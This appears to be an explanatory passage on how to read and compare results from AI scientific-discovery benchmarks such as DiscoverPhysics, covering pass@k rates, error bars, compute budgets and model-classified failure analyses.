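A milder version of this happened in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, which tested several ways of organising an agent around Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each method had three runs in each of the 11 public DiscoverPhysics worlds. Popper, a method in which the agent tries to refute its current hypothesis before submitting it, passed five of its 33 runs, in two worlds. EpiCompass, which keeps a tree of hypotheses and the evidence for and against each, also passed five, but in four worlds. Pass@1 is 15.2% for both, while pass@3 is 18.2% for Popper and 36.4% for EpiCompass.

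### The DiscoverPhysics results of May 2026

Wiemann and colleagues allowed up to sixteen rounds per run and reported these results on all 22 worlds:

| Model | Explanation score | Normalised error | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@5 | Worlds passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 50.0% | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 30.8% | 36.4% | 8 |
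| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% | 2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.22 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
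| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last column is pass@5 multiplied by 22, because with five runs per world pass@5 only records whether any run passed.

The error column is a geometric mean, which a few nearly perfect runs can lower greatly. For example, the geometric mean of 0.000001 and 1 is 0.001. GPT-5.5's average error of 0.002 is far below the limit of 0.1, but its error exceeded that limit in 20 of its 55 runs on the public worlds. Five models have an average error above 1, so they would have done about as well or better by always predicting the average position.

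The published rates also contain enough information to work out how consistent the two leaders were. Claude's pass@4 of 47.2% corresponds to 10.4 worlds, 0.6 fewer than the 11 it passed at least once. A world passed only once in five runs counts as 0.8 at k = 4, so there must be three such worlds. The same reasoning at smaller k gives the rest of this reconstruction:

| Passes in five runs | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
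|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 worlds | 14 worlds |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total passes | 29 of 110 runs | 24 of 110 runs |

Claude's lead comes from worlds that it passes in only some of its runs. Claude passed three worlds in at least four of the five runs, and GPT-5.5 passed four worlds that often. If two runs both have to pass, the models tie at 15.9%, and if all five have to pass, they tie at two worlds each.

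This matters for anyone who reads the 50% as the share of such problems Claude can solve. After five attempts, a scientist would have up to five different laws and no answer key to pick out the right one. If a world counted as solved only when at least three of the five runs were right, both models would solve five worlds, or 23%. A scientist could do better by testing the rival laws against each other, but that testing would be part of the discovery.

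Wiemann and colleagues instead suggest, based on the gap between pass@1 and pass@5, that reinforcement learning could raise scores on the benchmark, although the gain might not carry over to other scientific work. The gap is a sensible reason to expect higher scores, because reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, and a model that sometimes succeeds gives it attempts to reward. If only full passes earned a reward, Claude could learn nothing from the 11 worlds it never passed.

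### The error bars

The published pass@1 for Claude is 26.4% ± 0.3. Wiemann and colleagues calculated it by drawing runs at random from the same five per world, repeating this 1,000 times and averaging the results, rather than using the formula above. The 0.3 measures how much that average would shift if they repeated the draws. A hundred times as many draws would reduce it to 0.03 without adding any evidence about Claude. Pass@5 has no error bar because there is only one way to draw five runs from five, but this doesn't make the figure more certain.

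Most readers want to know how Claude would do in other worlds of this kind. To estimate that, treat each world as a single observation, the share of its five runs that passed. Claude's 22 shares have a mean of 0.264 and a standard deviation of 0.340, so the standard error of the mean is

0.340 / √22 = 0.073

Two standard errors on either side give an interval from 12% to 41%. For GPT-5.5 the interval runs from 6% to 37%.

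If only these 22 worlds matter, the standard error can leave out the differences between them and measure only how much the pass rate would vary with five new runs per world. If a share s of a world's five runs passed, the estimated variance of that share is s(1 − s)/4. Adding up these variances over the worlds, taking the square root and dividing by 22 gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points for Claude.

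| What would be repeated | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The random draws from the same runs (published) | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Five new runs in each of the same worlds | 3.1 points | 2.3 points |
| New runs in new worlds of the same kind | 7.3 points | 7.7 points |

The last row is a rough guide, because the designers chose the worlds by hand and not at random from a larger set. It still predicts how an agent would do on the next 22 worlds much better than the first row does.

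Claude leads GPT-5.5 by 4.5 points at pass@1, but the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points even if the worlds stay the same, so new runs could easily reverse the order. At pass@5 Claude leads by three worlds. In the case most favourable to Claude, it passed all eight worlds that GPT-5.5 passed and three more. Even then, if the two models were equally good and only one of them passed each of those three worlds, there would be a one in four chance that the same model passed all three. The results are therefore weak evidence about which of the two is better, though they are good evidence that both are far ahead of the other nine models.

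Extra runs would not narrow the interval much. With unlimited runs in the same 22 worlds, Claude's standard error for new worlds would fall only from 7.3 to 6.6 points. Doubling the number of worlds would reduce it to about 5.1, and spreading the same 110 runs over 110 worlds would reduce it to 4.2. But one run per world isn't enough to calculate pass@5 or to see how consistent an agent is, so a designer who has 110 worlds should still do repeated runs in some of them.

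Generated benchmarks often contain many related tasks, so Lorup calculates each main comparison in Openhagen Worlds twice, once redrawing individual puzzles and once redrawing whole families of puzzles. Across 84 puzzles, the model GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points below the scripted ideal solver. With individual puzzles redrawn, the 95% interval for the gap is 1 to 18 points. With families redrawn, it is 0 to 19, so the gap might not exist. Lorup also compares models on identical puzzles, so that no model benefits from getting an easier set.

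### Budgets that change the ranking

A pass rate also depends on how much the agent may do before it answers. In the tests by Wiemann and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had the lower prediction error at every limit on rounds, and Claude overtook it on explanation only at the full sixteen. A test limited to eight rounds would have shown GPT-5.5 ahead on both.

Agents with the same limit on rounds can run different numbers of experiments, because an agent can request several in one round. Zhao and colleagues tested the EvoSCM method and also ran three OpenAI models as plain agents, all with a limit of sixteen rounds. GPT-5.4 used 1,045 simulated experiments in total, GPT-5.5 used 2,206 and GPT-5.6 Sol used 5,296. The newer models passed more worlds but also collected far more data. Agents can also stop before they reach the limit. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*,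 a plain agent built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used an average of 5.5 rounds in DiscoverPhysics, and EpiCompass raised that to 7.7.

Thinking time is another budget. Wiemann and colleagues used each provider's default reasoning setting, which was "medium" for GPT-5.5 and "high" for Claude Opus 4.7. They couldn't compare how much the models thought because exact figures for OpenAI's models weren't available. They say higher settings might raise both scores.

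Openhagen Worlds shows how large this effect can be. Lorup ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash twice on the same 84 difficult puzzles:

| | Default effort, up to 16,384 tokens per call | Maximum effort, up to 393,216 tokens per call |
|---|---|---|
| All puzzles | 32 of 84 | 57 of 84 |
| Harder single questions | 19 of 42 | 29 of 42 |
| Long campaigns with several answers | 13 of 42 | 28 of 42 |

With a higher effort setting and token limit, the same model's success rate rose from 38% to 68%. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of the same puzzles, so its lead fell from 46 points to 17. The change in settings accounted for nearly two thirds of the apparent gap between the models. The experiment raised both settings together, so it can't separate their effects.

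The extra thinking was fairly inexpensive. At maximum effort, a puzzle cost about $0.12 at the easiest of the six levels and $0.53 at the hardest. At the default setting, the costs were about $0.07 and $0.27, measured on a larger set of puzzles from the same levels. A benchmark could therefore report pass rates at both settings, or plot pass rate against cost, so that readers could compare agents at a price they would pay.

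Tight limits also leave some runs without an answer, and the pass rate depends on how those runs are counted. On the easier puzzles, Flash succeeded in 58% of all its runs and 93% of those it finished. Another 37% of runs ended without a valid action, almost always because the model had hit its token limit twice in a row. A user with that limit would get the 58% rate. The higher figure probably overstates how well the model reasons, because a model is more likely to run out of tokens on the puzzles it finds hardest. DiscoverPhysics counts broken submissions as failures too. In the three-species world, Qwen3-235B submitted a function that crashed, and the scorer recorded an infinite error.

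### Later scores on DiscoverPhysics

The later results below come from the 11 public worlds, while the original ones include the private worlds. All runs had a limit of sixteen rounds. Pass@3 uses the largest k common to every row.

| Model and method | Worlds | Runs per world | pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, plain agent | All 22 | 5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.5, plain agent | All 22 | 5 | 21.7% | 30.8% |
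| GPT-5.5 with EvoSCM | 11 public | 5 | 56.4% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain agent | 11 public | 5 | 34.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with EvoSCM | 11 public | 5 | 43.8% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, plain agent | 11 public | 3 | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with EpiCompass | 11 public | 3 | 15.2% | 36.4% |

EvoSCM and EpiCompass are *scaffolds*, software that organises what a model does between its calls to the simulator. Zhao and colleagues report the highest scores in the table. With EvoSCM, GPT-5.6 Sol passed eight of the 11 worlds at least once in five runs, and the plain agent passed seven. Shetty and Braga-Neto found that experiments could settle every audited claim in at most nine of the public worlds, so eight is close to the most an agent could pass without guessing.

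Which model does best on EvoSCM depends on k. GPT-5.5 passed 31 of its 55 runs and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol passed about 24, but GPT-5.6 Sol passed at least once in eight worlds and GPT-5.5 in seven. With so few worlds, neither difference means much. GPT-5.5's pass rate of 56.4% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, calculated over worlds as before.

Some of EvoSCM's advantage may come from its authors' knowledge of physics, and perhaps of these worlds. In the two-particle worlds, the software tracks whether the agent has made certain checks, which a plain agent has to come up with on its own. These include measuring the force over at least an eightfold range of distances and, where the world allows it, starting experiments at different times. Such checks help reveal screening, an extra dimension or an oscillating force, which are all hidden features of public worlds.

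EvoSCM can also run two experiments with identical random noise, so the noise cancels when the agent subtracts one result from the other. A real instrument can't repeat its noise. The scores therefore show what the model and scaffold can do together in this simulator, and a test on the private worlds would help show how much the scores depend on checks that suit the public ones. When Zhao and colleagues replaced EvoSCM's choice of experiments with random ones, GPT-5.5's average explanation score fell from 0.75 to 0.47, below the plain agent's 0.52. This confirms that the choice of experiments matters, but doesn't show whether the gain comes from the method or the built-in checks.

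Gemini 4 Argon judged the Gemini results in place of Claude Opus 4.6, and a slightly more generous judge could change these rates noticeably. Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass@3 with EpiCompass and GPT-5.5's original pass@5 are both 36.4%, but Gemini 3.7 Flash passed four of 11 public worlds within three attempts, while GPT-5.5 passed eight of 22 within five.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* reports explanation scores for Claude Sonnet 5 but no pass rates. Its scaffold records lessons from practice runs and gives them to the agent in later runs. Over 15 test seeds, the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in the oscillator world and from 0.58 to 0.92 in the circle world. Each world's law was the same in practice and in the test, so the agent started the test with notes on it. These scores measure learning over repeated attempts, so they don't belong in a ranking of agents that start without notes.

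### Later scores on NewtonBench

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* also uses all 324 NewtonBench tasks, without measurement noise. The two Gemini models attempted each task three times, and Muse-Glimmer-30B attempted each twice. The score is pass@1, the share of runs in which the judge accepted the formula.

| Model | All tasks: plain agent | All tasks: EpiCompass | Hard laws in complex systems: plain agent | Hard laws in complex systems: EpiCompass |
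|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 7.4% | 17.6% |

The overall averages combine very different pass rates. As a plain agent, Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered 94% of the easy laws when the equation stood alone, but 12.5% of the hard laws inside complex systems. Each combination of law difficulty and setting makes up one ninth of the tasks, so a benchmark with a different mix would give the same agent a very different average. In the hardest combination, Muse-Glimmer succeeded in nine of 72 runs as a plain agent and 12 with EpiCompass, a difference that could be chance. None of the three models matched the 30% that GPT-5 reached there in 2025, although the judges and agent setups differed.

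The models also rank differently on the two benchmarks. As plain agents, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both beat Gemini 3.7 Flash on NewtonBench, but neither passed any DiscoverPhysics runs, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed two of 33. The benchmarks differ in noise, how much information the agent gets and whether its explanation is graded, and any of these differences could affect the ranking.

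## Comparing agents that pass equally often but fail differently

Two agents with similar pass rates can need different improvements. One may never think of the right law, while the other thinks of it and then makes a coding mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are a good test case because new runs in DiscoverPhysics could easily reverse their order by pass rate, and Wiemann and colleagues have published an analysis of why each failed.

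### Fifty failed runs

The analysis covers five runs per model in each of the eleven public worlds, for a total of 55 per model. It counts a run as failed if the prediction error was too high, whatever the explanation score. Claude failed 30 runs and GPT-5.5 failed 20.

The log of a run often exceeds 10,000 lines, so Wiemann and colleagues had a language model classify the failures in two stages. First, the model read the full log and a description of the true law, and wrote a short summary of the submitted law, the key mistake and up to six specific problems. Then it read the summary and chose one main cause from a list of seven the researchers had written in advance. The main cause was the missing ability that would most plausibly have changed the result.

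| What the agent failed to do | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Handle close approaches in the numerical integration | 2 | 8 |
| Design experiments that distinguish between rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Write code that matches its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Tell a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 |
| Act on warnings from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Judge when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 |
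| Total | 30 | 20 |

In the second stage, the model also recorded where in the agent's reasoning each failure occurred:

| Where the failure occurred | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution: right idea, wrong code | 8 | 8 |
| Reasoning: saw the evidence, drew the wrong conclusion | 10 | 5 |
| Self-monitoring: met a contradiction and ignored it | 8 | 2 |
| Prior knowledge: never considered the right class of law | 3 | 5 |
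| Perception: never extracted the signal from the data | 1 | 0 |

Claude's most common problem was experimental design. In the gravity world, the true acceleration is p₁/(2πp₂r), so doubling p₂ halves it. In one run, Claude never varied p₂ while holding p₁ and the distance fixed. It concluded that p₂ had no effect and left it out of the law.

In five other runs, Claude described the physics correctly but submitted code that didn't match its description. One was the Yukawa run in which it had the right function but fixed the force's strength at the wrong value. Four more failures came from treating a real effect as noise. In the dark matter world, Claude once measured accelerations near the particles that were 6.7 times as large as its model of the visible particles predicted. This was strong evidence of hidden sources, but Claude attributed it to noise and the chaotic motion of particles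 passing close to each other.

GPT-5.5 more often missed the right idea altogether. In one dark matter run, it described the visible particles as swinging around the centre as if on springs. It gave the probes a pull towards the centre and an attraction to each visible particle, with five adjustable constants in all. It didn't include hidden particles, and its predictions were far off. Its other main problem was numerical, as in the four Coulomb runs where it found the correct force but mishandled a particle heading straight for the source.

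Wiemann and colleagues conclude that Claude seems to have enough knowledge of physics but does not experiment in a disciplined way, while GPT-5.5 tends to miss hidden structure and write fragile code. They also attribute failures in the harder worlds mainly to too little experimentation. The first table only partly supports this, since poor experimental design or stopping too early was the main cause of 12 of the 50 failures. Better experiments might also have suggested the right kind of law in some of the other failed runs.

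### How different are the two models?

On prediction alone, Claude passed 45% of its runs and GPT-5.5 passed 64%, although Wiemann and colleagues call the two pass rates comparable. Because GPT-5.5 failed less often, comparing the share of failures due to each cause can mislead. Not considering the right kind of law accounts for 45% of GPT-5.5's failures and 20% of Claude's, but the counts are nine and six, out of 55 runs each. GPT-5.5's failures look concentrated partly because it had few of the other kinds. The two models differ more in failures of experimental design and numerical integration, by seven and six runs respectively.

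The analysis also leaves out every run that predicted well but explained badly. Under the full pass mark, GPT-5.5 passed only about 24 runs across all 22 worlds. Even if all of those were in public worlds, at least 11 of its 35 runs with good predictions failed on explanation. Studying these runs could show whether GPT-5.5 tends to fit the data without understanding it, as Wiemann and colleagues suspect. However, the unfair rubrics in the fractional and circle worlds may have caused some of the failures.

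The two models mostly failed in the same worlds. Wiemann and colleagues write that both "fail universally" in four of them. If this means that each model failed all five runs in each, those four worlds account for all 20 of GPT-5.5's failures and 20 of Claude's 30. Claude's other ten failures would then come from the remaining seven worlds, where GPT-5.5 passed all 35 runs on prediction.

In the shared worlds, different labels can describe very similar results. The three-species world contains particles with strengths of +1, +3 and −2, but all ten runs by the two models submitted a law that gave every particle the same strength. Such a law looks reasonable from far away, where many sources act like one source with their combined strength. Neither model released a probe close to a single isolated particle, which would have revealed that particle's strength. In two of its runs, Claude worked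 out separate strengths from the data but then discarded them as overfitting. A developer would want to know that Claude had come closer, even though a scientist would have received the same wrong law from both models.

### Can the classifier be trusted?

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out both stages of the classification, so it judged its own failures as well as the other agent's. It might score familiar ideas more leniently, which would make its own failures look like near misses. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and have released the output for each run so others can repeat the analysis with a different model.

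The amount of reasoning in the logs could also affect the comparison. A classifier can identify that code contradicts an agent's reasoning, or that the agent dismissed a signal as noise, only if the agent wrote its reasoning down. Claude has nine failures in these two categories and GPT-5.5 has none. If GPT-5.5's logs contain less of its reasoning, the classifier may have put some of its failures of this kind in other categories.

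The two tables also don't match well. The first has 15 runs in which the agent didn't consider the right kind of law. The second has a category with almost the same definition, called "prior knowledge", but it contains only eight runs, so at least seven of the 15 must be classified differently there. A failure often has several causes, and the classifier had to choose one. For example, GPT-5.5 once ran four fits in a row in the three-species world that all stalled at about the same error, and still didn't try another kind of law. Wiemann and colleagues use this to illustrate ignoring the fitting tool, but it would illustrate missing the right kind of law just as well.

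At least one diagnosis looks doubtful. The classifier attributed Claude's failure in a Yukawa run to code that assumed the source was at the origin, but according to the paper, the source is at the origin in all the two-particle worlds. Claude's code made the same assumption in its successful gravity run, as did Qwen3.5-397B's in a fractional-world run with almost no prediction error. Unless the source is elsewhere in the Yukawa test cases, something else caused the failure.

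### What repairing the code would change

One way to test a diagnosis is to ask what would happen without the supposed cause. The table shows how many of the 55 runs would pass on prediction if every run with a given kind of failure became a pass:

| Repair | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 (45%) | 35 (64%) | 10 runs |
| Numerical integration | 27 (49%) | 43 (78%) | 16 runs |
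| All execution failures | 33 (60%) | 43 (78%) | 10 runs |

Repairing only the integration failures widens the gap, because GPT-5.5 had most of them. Repairing everything classed as execution, which includes most or all of Claude's mismatches between words and code, leaves the gap unchanged. Repairing only one model's typical mistake therefore makes that model look better.

These figures are upper limits, because a run with repaired code might still fail if its law is wrong. The four Coulomb runs are the only integration failures that Wiemann and colleagues explicitly describe as having the correct force. If just those four became passes, GPT-5.5 would pass 39 runs, or 71%.

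The repair would show how many prediction failures come from numerical methods rather than physics. It would not give a new pass rate for the benchmark, because a run's explanation also has to pass. It would also provide no information about the private worlds.

A designer could make this repair without rerunning the agents. Most submissions contain a formula for the acceleration and code that moves the particles step by step. The scorer could run the formula alone in the benchmark's own simulator, including its softening near the source. Any failed submission that then passes had the right force but the wrong numerical method.

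### Two gates in Autonomous Science Bench

Some benchmarks can locate a failure by calculation, without asking a model to interpret a log. Wen and Liu (2026), in *Autonomous Science Bench*, give agents six research campaigns based on published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. The agent orders experiments in batches, and a simulated lab returns the recorded measurements, or in one campaign the output of a model from the original study. A trial has to pass two gates:

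- The discovery gate checks whether the agent's own experiments included enough good designs, such as proteins that respond to lead but not to zinc.
- The learning gate checks whether the agent's final model can rank designs it has never measured. A good design counts most at the top of the ranking. In third place it is worth half as much as in first, and in seventh place a third as much.

Ten agents each attempted every campaign three times, and 51 of the 180 trials passed. Of the 129 that failed, 29 missed only the discovery gate, 34 only the learning gate and 66 both. Nearly half of the failed trials therefore passed one of the two gates.

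GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rates, with 13 and 12 passes out of 18:

| Campaign | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclease enzymes | 3 passed | 3 passed |
| Lead biosensor | 2 passed, 1 missed discovery | 3 missed discovery |
| Propylene catalysts | 1 passed, 2 missed learning | 2 passed, 1 missed learning |
| Suzuki reactions | 3 passed | 2 passed, 1 missed discovery |
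| Oxygen-evolution catalysts | 3 passed | 3 passed |
| Magnetic alloys | 1 passed, 1 missed discovery, 1 missed both | 2 passed, 1 missed both |

If we count the gates separately, GPT-6 Astra passed each one 15 times, while Opus 5.5 passed the discovery gate 13 times and the learning gate 16 times. Opus 5.5 seems slightly weaker at finding good designs, mostly because of the biosensor campaign.

The scores behind those results make even that difference uncertain. In the biosensor campaign, the agent tests 30 of 677 protein variants and must find 21 good ones to pass. GPT-6 Astra found 21, 19 and 21, so both of its passes were exactly at the threshold. Opus 5.5 found 16, 19 and 17. With a threshold of 22, neither agent would have passed, and with a threshold of 19, GPT-6 Astra would have passed three times and Opus 5.5 once. The two agents ranked unseen variants about equally well.

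The contrast is clearer between two weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the learning gate in 11 trials and the discovery gate in five, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed learning in six and discovery in 11. Luna had the higher overall pass rate, 28% against Sonnet's 11%, but Sonnet's models ranked unseen designs well enough to pass the learning gate almost twice as often.

The campaign also affects which gate an agent misses. For the oxygen-evolution catalysts, the learning gate tests a region where the agent can't take measurements, and 13 of the 17 failed trials missed only that gate. In the biosensor campaign, 14 of the 23 failed trials missed only the discovery gate. A good result there is 21 out of 30, a success rate of 70%, so an agent has to do well early. The successful trials averaged that rate from the first of three rounds, while the failed ones reached it only in the last. If two agents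 attempted different campaigns, a reader could easily mistake these effects of the campaign for differences between the agents.

A gate can combine several requirements. In one nuclease trial, Sonnet 5.5 found 195 active enzyme variants, more than the 190 required, but failed because many were near-copies of each other and they covered only 142 of the required 175 families. The term "missed discovery" doesn't describe this lack of variety. The results also compare combinations of model and software, because the proprietary models worked inside their own companies' coding software while the three open-weight models used an independent program.

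### Finding a law and choosing it

An agent can also find a good law and then submit a different one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* measures this on 66 of its real-data problems. Yiming Huang, Ziche Liu and colleagues reran the code from each agent's saved log. Their software kept the constants the agent had fitted to the training data, replaced that data with the held-out test data, and recorded the predictions of every formula the agent had tried. The scorer could then grade each formula as if the agent had submitted it.

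On these problems, GPT-6's submissions averaged 0.53 in fit and GPT-5.4-mini's averaged 0.37. GPT-5.4-mini lost 0.14 by not submitting its best formula, and GPT-6 lost 0.03 to 0.04 the same way. If both had always submitted their best formula, the difference would have shrunk from 0.16 to roughly 0.06. Most of GPT-6's advantage in fit therefore seems to come from choosing well between formulas rather than thinking of better ones.

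Part of this loss is unavoidable, because an agent that tries more formulas is more likely to find one that fits the test data by chance. GPT-6 often compares more than five formulas in a single step, which makes its small loss more impressive.

Sometimes the training data isn't enough to choose between formulas, as with GPT-5.4-mini's six on the proton task. An agent would need scientific knowledge of how the law should behave at higher energies, and better statistics on the same data would not help.

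Huang and colleagues also tested how well a model chooses among answers from its own separate runs. GPT-5.4-mini attempted all 118 problems 20 times, then chose among its answers to each problem in groups of five, and finally among the four group winners. When choosing, it had the training data and the formulas but no test scores. Going from five attempts to 20 raised the best available score by 4.5 percentage points for fit and 5.3 for scientific validity. The scores of the model's chosen answers rose by less than two points on either measure.

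In 60% of the model's choices among five answers, another answer was at least as good as the one it chose on both fit and validity, and better on one of them. The model was therefore not simply trading fit for validity. Generating more laws will bring such a model little benefit until it gets better at choosing between them.

### Equal run lengths, opposite habits

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. For each question, the agent has 24 steps to set up the problem in PHREEQC, a widely used simulator, run it and find the answer in the output. The science is already known, so this isn't a discovery benchmark, but discovery benchmarks also require agents to run experiments and interpret the results.

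| Agent | Correct | Median steps, all questions | Median steps, failed questions | Failures that reached the 24-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 7 | 24 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | 8 | 24 | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 8 | 10 | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 7 | 7 | 0% |

All five agents typically took seven or eight steps. The Claude models usually ran out of steps on the questions they got wrong, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 used about as many steps on those they got wrong as on any other. A higher step limit might help the Claude models answer some of the questions they failed, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. It could do little for GPT-5.1, which never used all its steps on the questions it failed.

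GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have identical scores but did well on different questions. The questions come from 21 simulated situations. In one, GPT-5.2 got nine of ten questions right and GPT-5.1 got three. In another, GPT-5.2 got five right and GPT-5.1 got all ten.

Chance accounts for some of this, especially for GPT-5.1. Over four runs of the whole test, it got 42 questions right every time, 40 wrong every time, and the other 118 right in some runs and wrong in others. Its score ranged from 48.0% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.2's stayed between 54.0% and 56.0%. A single run would not have shown this difference in consistency either.

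### How to compare two agents

A designer can start by running both agents in the same worlds with the same budget and comparing their results world by world. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-6 with GPT-5.5 by randomly resampling their 118 problems 20,000 times, keeping the two models' scores on each problem paired. GPT-6 led by 1.2 percentage points on fit to real data, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 4.0, and by 14.2 points on recovering hidden laws, with an interval from 8.9 to 19.7. The models are therefore hard to separate on fit to real data but clearly different on recovering hidden laws. The intervals don't include the variation between repeated runs, which a designer could add by running each problem several times.

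The next step is to report each part of the pass mark separately. For DiscoverPhysics, that means counting the runs that passed on both prediction and explanation, on only one of them, and on neither. The distance from the threshold is also worth reporting, because the biosensor results show how much can depend on one or two measurements.

At least two raters should then classify the failures without knowing which agent produced them. None of the raters should be a model under test. They should be able to record several causes for a run, and a human expert should check a sample. In the chemistry test, a rater can see from the log that the simulator ran and the answer was wrong, but explaining why takes expertise. An expert who reviewed GPT-5.4's 55 errors found 33 in which the agent had confidently set up the wrong simulation and 12 in which the right answer was in the output but the agent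 didn't use it.

If two raters each used the seven DiscoverPhysics causes as often as the published table does, they would agree on about 19% of runs by chance. Agreement on 35 of the 50 runs would then give a Cohen's kappa of

(0.70 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) = 0.63

which would make the broad pattern believable but leave many individual labels in doubt.

The last method is to fix one suspected cause of failure, change nothing else, and run the agents again. Zhang and colleagues did this by changing how agents read the simulator's output. In one version, the agent received a list of section headings and had to open the sections it needed. In the other, it received the text directly, up to 100,000 characters. Gemini 3 Flash scored 23.5% with the headings and 47.0% with the text. With the text, it ran out of steps on 57 questions instead of 117, while its accuracy on the questions it answered in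 a readable form barely changed, from 94% to 92%. This is good evidence that the model had been failing because it ran out of steps rather than because it misunderstood the chemistry.

The same repair raised GPT-5.1's score from 54.0% to 63.5%, a net gain of 19 questions. The model got 42 questions right that it had previously missed, and missed 23 that it had previously got right. Some of those results would have changed in any rerun, so a fair comparison also requires rerunning the agent without the repair and counting only the improvement beyond that rerun's.

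## Judging what a pass says about real research

Readers of discovery benchmarks often want to know whether an agent that passes will make discoveries in a working laboratory. To test this directly, researchers would have to score many agents on a benchmark, give them all the same unsolved problems and see whether the higher scorers discovered more. That would be slow and expensive, so most of the evidence is indirect.

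### Right answers and the reasoning behind them

A pass is good evidence that an agent can solve new problems only if the method it used would work on them too. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) collected more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains to examine how the agents reached their answers. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation, while others require the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of the hypothesis-testing tasks, the agent identifies the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, heating the sample and holding it in a flame. A simulator calculates each colour change from thermodynamic data, and the sample can run out.

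The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled each step in a sample of the runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and linked the steps that depended on each other. A program could then search for patterns, such as a hypothesis with no test linked to it. On 25 runs that people also labelled, Claude agreed with them 95.7% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

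| What happened in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent obtained a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and designed no test for it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of runs in which an agent ignored some evidence, not the share of evidence ignored, so a run counts even if the agent used nine of its ten readings. The rate was highest, at 82%, in the procedural tasks, where a tool may return numbers that the agent doesn't need, and it was 60% in the hypothesis-driven ones. The 26% figure for revision is also hard to interpret alone, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. An untested claim appeared in 63% of the hypothesis-driven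 runs, which is a clearer sign of trouble.

An agent can easily reason carelessly and still answer correctly. The best agents scored almost perfectly on the most guided simulation tasks, although ignored evidence was most common in procedural work. If 90% of the runs in a domain succeeded and 82% ignored evidence, at least 72% would have done both. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scoring only the answers can't reveal these failures, and that nobody knows how reliable such an agent would be on new problems.

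That is a sound conclusion about a single pass. Repeated runs are more informative, because an agent that reasons carelessly should fail some of them. In the ion and molecular-structure tasks, the chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would do about as badly, since its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 3%.

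Ríos-García and colleagues also argue that better scaffolds can't repair the models' reasoning. In their analysis, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple scaffolds. EvoSCM, a more elaborate scaffold, greatly raised GPT-5.5's pass rate on DiscoverPhysics, though some of EvoSCM's checks suit the benchmark's public worlds. The newest model that Ríos-García and colleagues tested dates from September 2025, so their percentages may also be out of date for the agents of late 2026.

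### From one kind of task to another

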